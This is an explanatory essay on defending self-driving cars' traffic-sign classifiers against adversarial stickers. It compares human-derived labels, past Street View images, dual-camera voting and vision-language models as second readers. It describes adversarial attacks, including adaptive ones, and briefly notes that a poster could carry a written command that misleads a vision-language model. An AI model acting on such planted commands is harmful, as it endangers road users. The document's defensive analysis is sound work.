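Training labels usually name one correct class, but engineers can instead use labels that record how people's answers were divided. If six out of ten people read a distant sign as 30 and four as 80, the network learns to output probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Its uncertainty on such images then resembles people's, which could help a car decide when to slow down.

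This works less well against attacks. People almost unanimously identify a stop sign with a small sticker, so recording their answers produces nearly the same label as before. The network learns to ignore the sticker only if the training set contains signs with similar stickers. For distant speed-limit signs, training on people's doubts could even make the network less accurate, because the winning committee on the German benchmark read small digits better than people did.

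Other researchers train models to match human judgements of how similar two images are. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) compares one such model, AligNet, with a control model built from the same base. The researchers selected 200 pairs of images for which the two models' similarity ratings differed most. People consistently gave higher similarity ratings to the pairs that AligNet rated as more similar.

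The model had therefore learned something about human similarity judgments that carried over to new pairs. But a model's agreement with those judgments does not show that it resists attack, and for traffic signs it could be a disadvantage. People would probably rate a 30 sign and an 80 sign as very similar, while a car has to tell them apart. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) takes context into account to match people more closely, which seems more relevant to roads, where a sign's meaning can depend on its surroundings.

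A more promising use of human data is to train networks on maps of the image regions that people consider important for recognising an object. *Adversarial alignment* (2023) reports that attacks on networks trained this way changed the object more than the background. In all the other networks tested, even those trained to resist attacks, the background changed at least as much as the object. If an attacker has to alter the object itself, people may be more likely to notice. The paper also concludes that a network can tolerate attacks without seeing as people do.

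### Past images and maps

Etim (2024), in *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification*, checks a sign against older Google Street View images, which a sticker added later cannot change. The car uses its location to retrieve three earlier images of the sign, classifies them and the current image with the same network, and accepts the majority of the four answers. A car that knows its route can retrieve and classify the earlier images before it reaches the sign.

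Etim added digital shadows to five signs, and the classifier misread all of them with 78 to 94 per cent confidence. The vote corrected all five, while a network trained on images with shadows corrected only two.

The classifier read all 15 past images correctly, and the three votes from past images always outnumbered the one from the current image, so the current image could not affect the outcome. The method is in effect a map lookup that uses photographs in place of a stored sign type. If a crew has replaced a yield sign with a stop sign since the photographs were taken, the vote will make the car yield.

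Genuine changes may also be far more common than attacks. Suppose crews have changed 1 sign in 1,000 since the last photograph, and attackers have successfully altered 1 in 100,000. Of every 101 conflicts that these two causes produce, 100 would come from genuine changes, and the vote would get all 100 wrong.

Etim proposes a warning when past and present readings disagree, which is safer than a vote. The car could then follow the more cautious reading, for example by stopping if either source shows a stop sign. However, there is no equally safe default when the speed limit on a fast road is in doubt.

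Checking for past images of a sign might reveal a poster designed to look like a stop sign to the car, but it would also flag every temporary sign at roadworks as suspect, because new signs have no past images either. An altered sign can also enter the image record if it is still standing when the Street View car passes. A conventional map has similar weaknesses, although a road authority could update it on the day a sign changes.

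### Two cameras and several frames

Unlike old photographs, extra cameras and frames show the sign as it is now. Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2026), in *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles*, combined a wide and a narrow camera view. Their software first reduces the number of brightness levels and smooths the image, which can remove faint attack patterns. It then softens the classifier's probabilities with a temperature of 3 and selects the camera with the lower entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

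H = −Σ p × log p

Finally, it takes a weighted vote over five to seven frames, giving sharper images with more contrast a greater say.

The researchers tested this on 100 one-second recordings of signs and traffic lights, with added attacks, rain, glare and dirt. With the defence, the system missed or misread 18.2 per cent of the altered objects, compared with 37.4 per cent without it. They then designed attacks with full knowledge of the defence. The defence reduced the success rate of one such attack from 42.1 to 26.4 per cent. This is a relative reduction of 37 per cent, compared with 51 per cent in the original test, so the defence kept most of its benefit against that attack.

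Choosing the more certain camera is risky when someone has altered a sign to produce high confidence in a wrong reading. Suppose one camera's detector gives the attacked stop sign from the earlier example a probability of 0.999 of being a speed limit, while the other's gives "stop" a probability of 0.947, as for the clean sign. After softening, the entropies are about 0.49 and 0.88, so the software selects the first reading, which is wrong. In practice both cameras record the same sticker and use the same kind of detector, so they may both be wrong. Voting over frames has the same limit, because a sticker stays in place from one frame to the next.

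The vote also adds 167 to 233 milliseconds, which would leave the car in the earlier example about one second of its 1.2-second margin. Joshi and colleagues attribute 12.0 per cent of motorway errors to this delay in one part of their paper and 24.1 per cent in another, so its effect is uncertain. Extending the vote to 30 frames improved accuracy only slightly and took one second.

In 89 of the 548 remaining failures, the system read a stop sign as permission to go. The second camera costs 400 to 600 dollars, and the pair needs recalibrating every 500 kilometres or every month, whichever comes first. A car that covers 15,000 kilometres a year would need 30 recalibrations a year, so a carmaker would have to automate the process.

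### A vision-language model as second reader

A different kind of model is less likely to share the detector's weaknesses. In *Human-in-the-loop Reasoning For Traffic Sign Detection*, Azarafza, Idrees and colleagues (2024) paired the fast detector YOLO with Video-LLaVA, a model that answers questions about video. Using driving-simulator recordings of speed-limit signs, they report that the combination worked in heavy rain and under overcast skies, conditions that hindered YOLO.

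People guided the model's prompts, so the design avoids waiting for people during the drive only if they finish this work beforehand. The test covered bad weather, not attacks. Speed is another obstacle, since the related model LLaVA was too slow to keep up with the camera in the earlier example. The car could use the second model only for signs on which other evidence conflicts.

An attacker would often need to fool both models, because a sticker optimised against YOLO may not affect a vision-language model, and a written command that misleads the vision-language model may not affect YOLO. But one poster could carry both the sticker's pattern and the command, and heavy rain obscures the same digits for both models. Engineers also lose the second check if they use the vision-language model only to train a smaller network, because the car then runs a single network that may have inherited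 the vision-language model's mistakes.

### Which designs keep a person's independence

Of these substitutes for a person, past images are the least likely to share the classifier's mistake after a recent attack, because the attacker cannot alter them. A vision-language model is somewhat independent of the sign classifier, but how much is unknown until someone measures the error consistency between the two on altered signs. Extra frames and a second camera mostly repeat the same classifier's output from another position.

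Networks trained on human judgements are better described as improved first readers. They reproduce what people said about the training images, but they are not guaranteed to respond as people would to a new kind of alteration. Results from tests under attack suggest that a preference for shape may carry over to new alterations better than copied answers do. Redesigned signs also improve the first reader, but a driver can still read them independently.

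Temporary signs remain difficult for all of these designs. There are no past images of them, and Joshi and colleagues report an average precision, a combined measure of missed and false detections, of only about 38 per cent on construction-zone and other non-standard signs. The crew that puts up such a sign knows what it means, so if they enter its meaning in a shared map before opening the road, approaching cars get a human reading without waiting for one.
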